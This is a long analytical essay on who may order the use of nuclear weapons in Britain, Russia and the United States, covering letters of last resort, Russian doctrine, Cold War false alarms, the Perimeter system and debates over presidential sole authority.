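When someone doubts Britain's independence from its allies, ministers tend to repeat that the decision is the prime minister's alone. In a House of Lords debate on 3 June 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Nuclear Deterrent Debate* (2025), Lord Coaker argued that the prime minister's exclusive right to decide guarantees the deterrent's independence. A month later Britain and France declared that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. When an MP asked what this meant for national control, Pollard answered that "only the Prime Minister can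 authorise the firing of the UK's nuclear weapons", according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons, says minister*.

The word "our" also limits the 2026 sentence to the missiles on Britain's submarines. Britain is buying at least 12 F-35A jets for NATO's nuclear mission. British pilots will fly them, but in a crisis the jets could carry American bombs that remain under American control, and a British prime minister could not release those bombs alone.

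The chief of the defence staff, the head of the armed forces, advises the prime minister and passes on the order. The order then goes to the submarine through the naval headquarters at Northwood, outside London, where officers authenticate it in pairs. Much of what the public knows about this process comes from *The Human Button*, a BBC documentary of December 2008. In it Charles Guthrie, chief from 1997 to 2001, said that a chief who believed the prime minister had gone mad would make sure that nobody obeyed the order. He explained that prime ministers direct the chief and do not tell a sailor to fire, and that the forces owe their ultimate loyalty to the monarch.

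Guthrie's remark describes what one former chief expected to happen. The published policy gives the chief no right to consent or refuse. Officers need not obey unlawful orders, but British policy documents do not cover the harder case of a lawful order that the chief thinks disastrous.

### The letters of last resort

Britain has no fixed line of succession for prime minister. The monarch appoints a new one, which might be impossible after an attack on London. Prime ministers therefore choose one or more deputies for nuclear decisions, usually without naming them in public. Denis Healey, one of Harold Wilson's deputies, later said he would have found it very hard to order retaliation.

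Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, in case the deputies are also dead. A copy goes into a safe on each boat. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state and nobody with authority is left to give orders. If this never happens, officials destroy the letter unread when the prime minister leaves office.

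The contents are secret, but former officials and historians have described the usual choices. The prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use personal judgement, or go under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia.

The prime minister's choice among these options determines who decides on nuclear use. An instruction to hold fire is plainly the prime minister's decision. An instruction to retaliate is largely the prime minister's decision too, although the commander has to judge whether the conditions for opening the letter exist. If the prime minister leaves the matter to the commander's judgement, the commander decides, and the letter is a form of predelegation. Under the last option, a foreign leader may decide.

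The British formula is correct as a matter of legal authority. The commander's right to act still comes from the prime minister, so only the prime minister has authorised anything. The British public, unlike American voters in 1964, has also long known about the arrangement. The 2021 promise of political control "at all times" is harder to defend, because a politician may have written the order years earlier without knowing who would attack or why, and no politician would be alive to withdraw it.

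Unlike an automatic system that fires when its sensors report an explosion, the letter leaves a person to judge the situation, which is compatible with Britain's 2022 pledge on human control. The commander could still be wrong, because a submarine at sea has few ways to find out what has happened at home, and broken communications can look like a destroyed government. A commander who has lost contact can reduce this risk by waiting and listening. The 2021 review put British submarines at several days' notice to fire, and an enemy who has not found the submarine cannot destroy its missiles.

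### Why the submarines have no coded lock

British submarines have not relied on coded locks like the American PALs. If the unlocking code were kept in London, an attack there could destroy it, and a commander with a letter ordering retaliation could not fire the missiles. A code stored on board would survive, but it would give less protection against an unauthorized launch by the crew. Both the letters and the lack of coded locks allow a submarine to act without help from the shore if it has to.

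The Royal Navy, like the American navy, had little reason to fear that anyone would capture its weapons at sea. It also seems to have opposed coded controls partly out of pride. According to documents that the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007, the navy objected in the 1960s that such controls would imply that senior officers might defy orders. *Newsnight* also found that the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. The last of those bombs left service in 1998.

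The navy depends on procedures instead. Officers authenticate the firing message together, different people hold the keys to the safes, and the captain and the weapons engineer each have a separate part in the launch. No single officer can fire a missile, but enough of the crew acting together physically could, without an order from the prime minister. Britain accepts some risk of an unauthorized launch (the "never" side of the dilemma) to be surer that the missiles can be fired when ordered (the "always" side).

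### Russia: the same sentence in two doctrines

On 2 June 2020 President Vladimir Putin approved the *Basic Principles of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* by Decree no. 355. It was the first Russian document devoted to nuclear deterrence that the government had published in full. Under the document, the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons ("Решение о применении ядерного оружия принимается Президентом Российской Федерации"). The general military doctrine of 2014 already had the same rule.

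Putin replaced the 2020 document with a new version by Decree no. 991 of 19 November 2024, during the war in Ukraine. The new version kept the sentence on who decides word for word but broadened the circumstances in which the president may decide to use nuclear weapons.

| Subject | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president | The president, in identical words |
| Conventional attack on Russia | When the existence of the state is in danger | When the attack critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity |
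| Conventional attack on Belarus | No separate provision | The same threshold as for Russia |
| Warning that could justify use | Reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies | The same, and also a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border |

Neither doctrine obliges the president to use nuclear weapons when a condition is met. Both reserve the right to use them, so each new condition widens the president's discretion. The conditions about warning also give influence to whoever tells the president that the information is "reliable", and the doctrines do not specify who that is or what standard applies.

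Unlike Macron's speech and the British booklets, the Russian sentence has no word for "only". It very likely still excludes everyone else, as most readers will assume, but it could instead describe the normal procedure, with the exceptions set out in secret documents.

Under both doctrines, the defence ministry works through the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, to plan and carry out military measures for deterrence. Neither doctrine gives the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff any part in the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to unofficial accounts, however, each has a briefcase like the president's, called a Cheget, which connects its holder to the nuclear command network. Specialists disagree on whether these two briefcases are for consultation, for backup, or for a second person to confirm the president's order.

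A Cheget only sends permission to the General Staff, which issues the launch orders and the codes that unlock the weapons. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Bruce Blair concluded that the Soviet General Staff held those codes itself. If that is still true, the generals have the means to launch even though the legal right to decide belongs to the president. Blair's evidence came from the Soviet period and the years just after it, so it is a weak guide to the procedures of 2026.

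The Russian constitution is clearer about succession than the doctrines are. Under Article 92, the prime minister temporarily takes over when the president cannot carry out his duties. Boris Yeltsin made a planned transfer of this kind in November 1996, when he handed his powers, including control of the nuclear forces, to Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin for heart surgery and took them back within a day. The article names nobody after the prime minister, so it does not say who would take over if a surprise attack killed both men. The Soviet Union had built a system called Perimeter to send a launch order if its leaders were dead, but neither doctrine mentions it.

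### What the texts omit about delegation and succession

The French 2007 decree is the only one of these texts on nuclear authority that provides for a successor, although it does not identify one. Disclosing that there is a successor but not who it is makes some strategic sense, because an enemy who knew all the successors could try to kill them, and an enemy who believed there were none might hope to paralyse the French forces by killing the president.

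The British statement that "only the Prime Minister" can authorise the use of nuclear weapons leaves out two exceptions that exist in practice, the deputies and the letters. Taken literally, it would mean that the submarines could never fire once the prime minister was dead, which would defeat the purpose of keeping them at sea. The statement is accurate only if "authorise" includes choosing a deputy and writing a letter in advance. In Russia, identifying even the first successor requires reading the doctrine together with the constitution.

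None of the French, British or Russian texts forbids the leader to give a commander permission in advance, or discloses whether a leader has done so. The American precedent is a reason not to treat that omission as a denial, but it isn't evidence that France or Russia has delegated in the same way. Britain is the only one of the three where outsiders know of a standing arrangement under which a military officer might have to decide alone, and they know of it mainly from former officials and historians.

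## 1979 to 1995: false alarms and automatic launch systems

A leader with the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons may do so because of a false report of attack. The risk is greatest under launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. States consider it so that they can launch their missiles before an enemy destroys them in their silos. This leaves the leader very little time to decide. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and a missile from a submarine could take much less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

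A human decision can prevent an accidental war if somebody uses the minutes after an attack warning to find out that the warning is false. People did so in November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. Nearly all of them were duty officers, and a leader took part only in 1995.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation moved to the live warning display for reasons that nobody could explain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials had refused for lack of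 funds.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described the response in a report to Carter. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, forwarded the report with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon saw that the warning satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars had not detected any of the 200 or more submarine missiles shown on the display either. A conference of command posts judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board.

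Accounts differ on how far the response went. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019) also says bombers and missiles were on full alert. A later National Security Archive posting says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

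Carter did not learn of the alarm until it was over. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that, according to reports, neither the president nor the secretary of defense had heard about it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. But Carter shared the objection, writing on Brown's report that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

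A false alarm may have come within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this story to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, but Gates gives the cause as an exercise tape, which fits the November one. He may have combined the two incidents.

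### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at a backup command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, but nobody acted. The alarm of 3 June lasted half an hour. The sources disagree on some of the times. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, compared them in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

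| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
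| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

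The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the problem. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he considered the situation "very serious". He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

Carter saw a fact sheet about the first June alarm two days after it happened, according to a White House note at the National Security Archive. He asked what had triggered the display, and Brzezinski answered in *Missile Warning Incident* that the experts did not yet know. They later blamed the chip, although NORAD could not reproduce the failure in tests. Podvig notes that random twos do not explain the displays of 9,000 missiles in May and six missiles on 6 June.

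Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Podvig is less reassured, because the officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the Pentagon upgraded its conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. He thinks that procedures designed for a surprise attack pushed them to respond this way, and that a human in the loop therefore guarantees little. A more sophisticated display, perhaps an AI-generated one, might be even harder to dismiss.

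The senators are right that nobody took an irreversible step, and starting bomber engines is far from ordering an attack. But Podvig's criticism fits SAC's rule at the time, which required the duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After June, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

### September 1983: five missiles

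Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the commander on duty at a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the period as one of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Their sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as flames from rocket engines.

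Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so five made little sense. No radar had confirmed the launches either. The missing confirmation was weak evidence at first, because ground radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon, but it became stronger with every minute. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he was not certain. This took some courage, because the designers of the satellite system had deliberately left the assessment to computers.

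The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war, which probably overstates how close a launch was. The computer automatically sent alarms up the chain of command, and at least three higher command centres, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed this one. The alarm does not reach the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, in any of these accounts.

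Soviet forces at the time also planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and waited to launch until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because nobody can know what his superiors would have done with a confirmed warning at such a tense time.

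### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a real rocket, which scientists had launched from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from there, and on radar it resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded its radars before a larger strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

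The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes of the alarm, radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alert ended. Some Western analysts consider this one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Sceptics answer that relations with the United States were good and that nobody would expect a war to begin with one missile. Some also suspect that Yeltsin dramatised the story to distract Russians from the war in Chechnya.

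American officers had faced a similar problem in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In both cases the sensors had correctly detected a launch, so checking them for faults would not have helped. People had to work out where the missile was going and why it had been fired.

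Yeltsin is the only leader known to have considered one of these four alarms while it lasted. In the other three, reserving the decision to the leader helped indirectly, because the officers who received the warning could not normally order a launch themselves. They had to persuade someone else that the attack was real, and the evidence proved unreliable before they could.

### What an alarm is worth

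Doubting a warning of nuclear attack may seem reckless, but it is usually correct, because attacks are so much rarer than faults. An example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day. A satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm a year. The daily chance of a true alarm is then 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099, and the daily chance of a false alarm is 1/365, or about 0.00274. The probability that an alarm is real is:

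0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00274) ≈ 0.0036, or about 0.4%

Suppose a radar also detects 99% of attacks, independently of the satellites, and wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of their false alarms. Over 10 million days, about 27,000 years, there would be 100 attacks on average.

| Evidence of attack | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 99 | 27,397 | 0.4% |
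| Satellites and radar | 98 | 27 | 78% |

A system that launches missiles as soon as satellites signal an attack would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a year. If it waits for radar to confirm the signal, it would do so about once in 1,000 years, but it would miss one more attack in every 100. Even then, 22% of the alarms that pass both checks would be false.

An officer improves these odds only if she has evidence independent of the satellite display, such as radar data or an implausible number of missiles, or can wait for it. If she sees only the display and approves every alarm, the system fires as often as it would without her, but a little later. Rejecting every alarm would nearly always be right, but she would also reject the warning of a real attack.

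Waiting helped during a false alarm on 3 October 1979. A radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which was predicted to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom, who was on the conference call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown but decided against it because no other radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

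The calculation also depends on the two sensors failing independently. If a shared fault caused the radar to confirm 1 in 10 of the satellites' false alarms, the share of confirmed alarms that were real would fall from 78% to about 3%. In June 1980 SAC and the Pentagon both saw missiles on their displays, but these were not independent warnings, because NORAD's faulty equipment had supplied both sets of numbers. Direct feeds from the satellites and radars exposed the error.

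The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the satellites alone would be real about 27% of the time. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, lists low tension as one reason to doubt the November 1979 alarm. A leader may understand the political situation better than a radar officer, but in a crisis, knowing about the tension makes a false alarm easier to believe.

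How often real systems give false alarms depends on what one counts. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (March 1978), Brzezinski told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had assessed "no" confidence in all of them. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 alone about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones.

### The case for waiting

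Launch on warning leaves little time to gather independent evidence. Supporters value the option because an enemy who expects the missiles to be launched before an attack hits them has less to gain from attacking. The president can also decline to use it. But a president who waits for better evidence may lose the missiles, which creates pressure to launch. Bruce Blair argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include an option to launch under attack. Until then, by his account, one safeguard had been to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

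Odom wanted to move away from quick launch. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, which he wrote after the June 1980 alarms, he compared American war plans to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted the United States to be able to absorb a very large attack and respond under the president's control, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He admitted it was doubtful that the country's leadership would survive a Soviet strike on the command system.

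The danger of false warning outlasted the Cold War. In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), former ministers, generals and diplomats urged all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards against it. Internal reviews would be easier to start than arms control because they need no treaty or verification. But better safeguards do not remove the problem that Odom identified, because a state can risk waiting only if somebody will still be able to order retaliation afterwards.

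### Perimeter

The Soviet Union tried to solve that problem with Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, a system that could order retaliation after an American strike had killed the leadership. It went into service in the mid-1980s. The most common account, which draws heavily on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes five steps.

1. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership or the General Staff activates the system, which otherwise stays dormant.
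2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, including light, radiation, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether communication with the political and military leaders still works. If it does, the decision stays with them.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, a few duty officers in a deep bunker can decide to launch special command rockets.
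5. These rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, they send launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

Here the leader gives permission in advance by activating the system, and the crew makes the last decision. The arrangement resembles a British letter of last resort that leaves the choice to the submarine commander. But the crew's decision may be close to a formality. Officers in a sealed bunker would have little evidence except what the system gave them, and it is unclear whether their orders allowed them to refuse once the conditions were met. According to the National Security Archive, Blair was uneasy that Perimeter put launch orders "in the hands of a few, with so much automation".

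Accounts conflict on whether the crew was necessary. In interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, some former Soviet officials described sensors that could trigger the command rockets without anyone's approval. Others said the leadership had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it.

Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. In December 2011 Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system still existed and was on duty. But in 2012 the National Security Archive wrote that it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s. No public evidence shows how much today's version depends on a human crew.

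Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no missiles would be launched. If the warning was real, the Soviet Union could retaliate even if the leader was dead, so the leader would not have to launch early for fear of losing the chance.

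This argument holds up well for false alarms like those of 1979 to 1983, because a nuclear explosion on a country's own soil is far better evidence of attack than a satellite signal. It is weaker if a real explosion has another cause, such as an accident or terrorism, and is mistaken for an attack. Perimeter's two conditions are not independent, because one explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut communications with the leadership. The mistake would be most likely during a crisis, when the system was active.

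Critics add that Perimeter could not deter Americans who hoped to win by killing the Soviet leaders, because the Soviet Union, unlike North Korea, kept its arrangement secret. Secrecy did not weaken Yarynich's argument, because he said the system was meant to reassure those leaders.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

In the 1980s, Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked US courts to rule on launch on warning. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that worried about military reliance on computers, supported him. Johnson argued that the time for a decision was so short that computers would in effect make it, which would unlawfully hand them the president's decision. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported his argument that launch on warning would also violate Congress's authority to declare war.

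Johnson sued the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger. At a hearing in July 1985, Johnson's lawyer asked the court to declare the capability to launch on warning unconstitutional, according to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals' *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). She was seeking a declaratory judgment, a ruling that states what the law is without ordering anyone to act.

The courts declined to decide that question. A district judge had dismissed the case in July 1984 because it raised political issues that courts were not competent to settle. American judges often leave military and foreign policy to the president and Congress for this reason. In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal, but on the ground that there was no evidence the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy.

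Johnson was challenging a capability, but the appeals court wanted evidence of a policy, which would most likely be in secret war plans. He sued again over the way the government was implementing launch on warning. That case reached the same court in 1988 and also failed without a ruling on whether the practice was lawful. Judge Beezer wrote the opinion.

In defence of the government's position, computers only warn and the president still has the legal authority to decide. Hart and Goldwater had made the same point about the 1980 alarms, writing that "we are not controlled by them". Johnson questioned what the president could do with that authority in a few minutes. The president could make a real decision with independent evidence, such as direct reports from satellites and radars, but approval would be little more than a formality if the only evidence was a computer's conclusion that an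 attack had begun.

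## 1973 to 2026: the objection that one person is too few

Clifford Johnson feared that computers would leave the president too little say in the decision, but a more common complaint about sole authority is that it gives the president too much power. It stops everyone else from starting a nuclear war, but a president's order would be valid even if the president were mistaken, drunk, ill or reckless.

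### From the alarm to the silo

Outsiders know more about the American launch procedure than about any other, mostly from former officers and officials. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes it partly from interviews with Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, and Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces.

If Russia launched land-based missiles, they would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's war room. Officers there would rate their confidence that the attack was real. They would add more senior people to a conference call, and in a massive surprise attack they would probably add the president immediately. Ground radars could pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch,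 so the president might have to start weighing a response before this second source of evidence was available.

The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options, which are in a "black book" inside the football, the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president. Jimmy Carter found an earlier version of the book too complicated for a quick decision, and a former aide has compared the simplified one to a breakfast menu. The president can also ask planners for a new option, if there is time, or do nothing. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

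To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code on a card called the biscuit. The war room then sends the forces an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with codes from their own safes.

On a submarine, four officers take part in the launch. On land, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the two officers in a crew must turn their keys together. Each crew's turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still fly if the other three crews refused, and nobody could recall them.

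| Step | Approximate time | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites almost at once, radar after about 10 minutes | Whether an attack is under way |
| Conference | Begins within minutes of the warning | How good the evidence is and what the options are |
| President's choice | Less than 10 minutes | Nobody else has to approve it |
| Proof of identity and transmission | About 1 minute | Whether the order comes from the president |
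| Launch | About 2 minutes on land, 15 on submarines | Whether the codes match |

Advisers can argue during the conference that a strike is unwise, but the president can overrule them. After the president decides, the routine checks cover only whether the order is authentic. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of the system, "It's not designed to debate the decision."

Commanders have also lost most of their earlier power to act alone. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal predelegation, which let NORAD's commander use low-yield weapons in air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. These changes made unauthorised use less likely and made the decision to use nuclear weapons depend even more on the president's judgement.

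### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He explains in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* that he had assumed some check stopped one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

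The Air Force removed Hering from the course. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force said the answer to his question was beyond his "need to know", and Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. An Air Force panel recommended his discharge. After two years of appeals, he left the service and became a truck driver.

Hering argued that his oath obliged him to carry out only lawful orders, and that an officer about to turn a launch key could not tell whether the order was lawful. He did not claim a right to refuse lawful orders. His concern about lawfulness differs slightly from his question about sanity, because a president's sanity does not determine whether an order is lawful.

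The Air Force had some reason to worry about officers who wanted to judge each order for themselves. If crews stopped to investigate, an enemy might doubt that they would retaliate, and a crew underground has almost no information to investigate with. Kehler, who spent years in launch control centres, later told the Senate that he'd had no way to know whether a target was lawful and had relied on his superiors. If crews rely on their superiors, Hering's question is left to the few people who might speak to the president.

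### Schlesinger and Milley

During the Watergate scandal, President Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically. Slate reports that he told dinner guests he could leave the room and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, reportedly told military leaders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) treats these accounts as second-hand but plausible.

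On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She was concerned that Trump might act recklessly. Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack.

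In a memorandum to Congress in September 2021, Milley wrote that he belonged to the "chain of communication" and not to the chain of command. He described his role as joining the conference that authenticates a launch order and making sure the president was fully informed. By this account, he was reminding officers to follow a procedure that already included him. His instruction could have given him time to argue with Trump, but it gave him no veto.

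Schlesinger's position may have been a little stronger. Under current law, the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander of the forces, and does not include the chairman. But the law lets the president direct otherwise, and Knight-Boyle notes that officers would not have been obliged to follow either man's instruction. Both episodes suggest that people close to a president may want a second person's consent badly enough to improvise a requirement for it. If that had worked, unelected officials would have blocked an elected president under an arrangement unknown to the public.

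### The duty to refuse

On 14 November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons, the first on the subject by a foreign affairs committee in either chamber since 1976. Trump had recently threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Senator Chris Murphy said his colleagues feared that an unstable president might order a nuclear strike that went against the national interest.

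In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Peter Feaver, the political scientist who described the always/never dilemma, distinguishes two cases. If the military wakes the president to report an attack, the president has only minutes to decide, and Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president ordered. If the president instead wakes the military to demand a strike, the president would need help from many people, who would ask why.

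Kehler testified that the military must refuse an unlawful order, including a nuclear one. To be lawful, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. If he had doubted that an order was lawful, he said, he would have replied that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, and Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, expected the president to have the secretary of defense repeat the order. If the general still resisted, the president would need a new secretary or a new general, and the country would have a constitutional crisis.

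This duty probably offers decent protection against an unexpected order in peacetime. Even a few hours of questions could give a president time to calm down or the cabinet time to act. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can transfer an incapacitated president's powers to the vice president. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

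The protection is weaker in a crisis or a war. Lawyers have already approved the options in the black book, so a president who picks one has an apparently lawful plan. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) thought an unjustified order could well succeed if the president chose an existing option against Russia, China or North Korea. After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked whether such a choice would get any new legal review. Kehler answered that more legal discussion would be "appropriate" if events differed completely from what the planners had assumed, but he did not say it would be required.

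Lawful strikes can also be terrible decisions. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that killing 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, though the president would have to show that the strike would have that effect. Weaver was not very worried about a president suddenly going mad in peacetime, but he thought there was much less protection against one who behaved erratically during a war.

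It is also unclear who would have the chance to refuse. McKeon described a chain of command that passes through the secretary of defense and the head of Strategic Command. Blair described a shorter route, in which the war room sends the order directly to the submarines, bombers and missile crews. If Blair was right, refusal might depend on the general or admiral on duty there. An officer who refuses a lawful order risks prison in peacetime and possibly death in wartime. Booker asked for cases in the past 50 years in which American officers had refused unlawful orders, and Kehler said he knew of none in which officers had intentionally been given such orders.

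Senator Ed Markey did not want the country to rely on generals to restrain a president, because the president had appointed most of the people who would have to object. Senator Marco Rubio worried instead that officers and "bunker lawyers" might disobey any order they disliked. Both objected to a safeguard that depends on individuals deciding, under great pressure, how far their duty goes.

### Three remedies

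Most proposals for reform leave retaliation to the president and restrict a first strike. A bill from Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They first introduced it in September 2016, when Barack Obama was president, so it did not begin as a reaction to Trump's presidency. Senator William Fulbright had proposed a similar rule in 1972, as Whitlark (2019) notes in an essay urging caution about such legislation.

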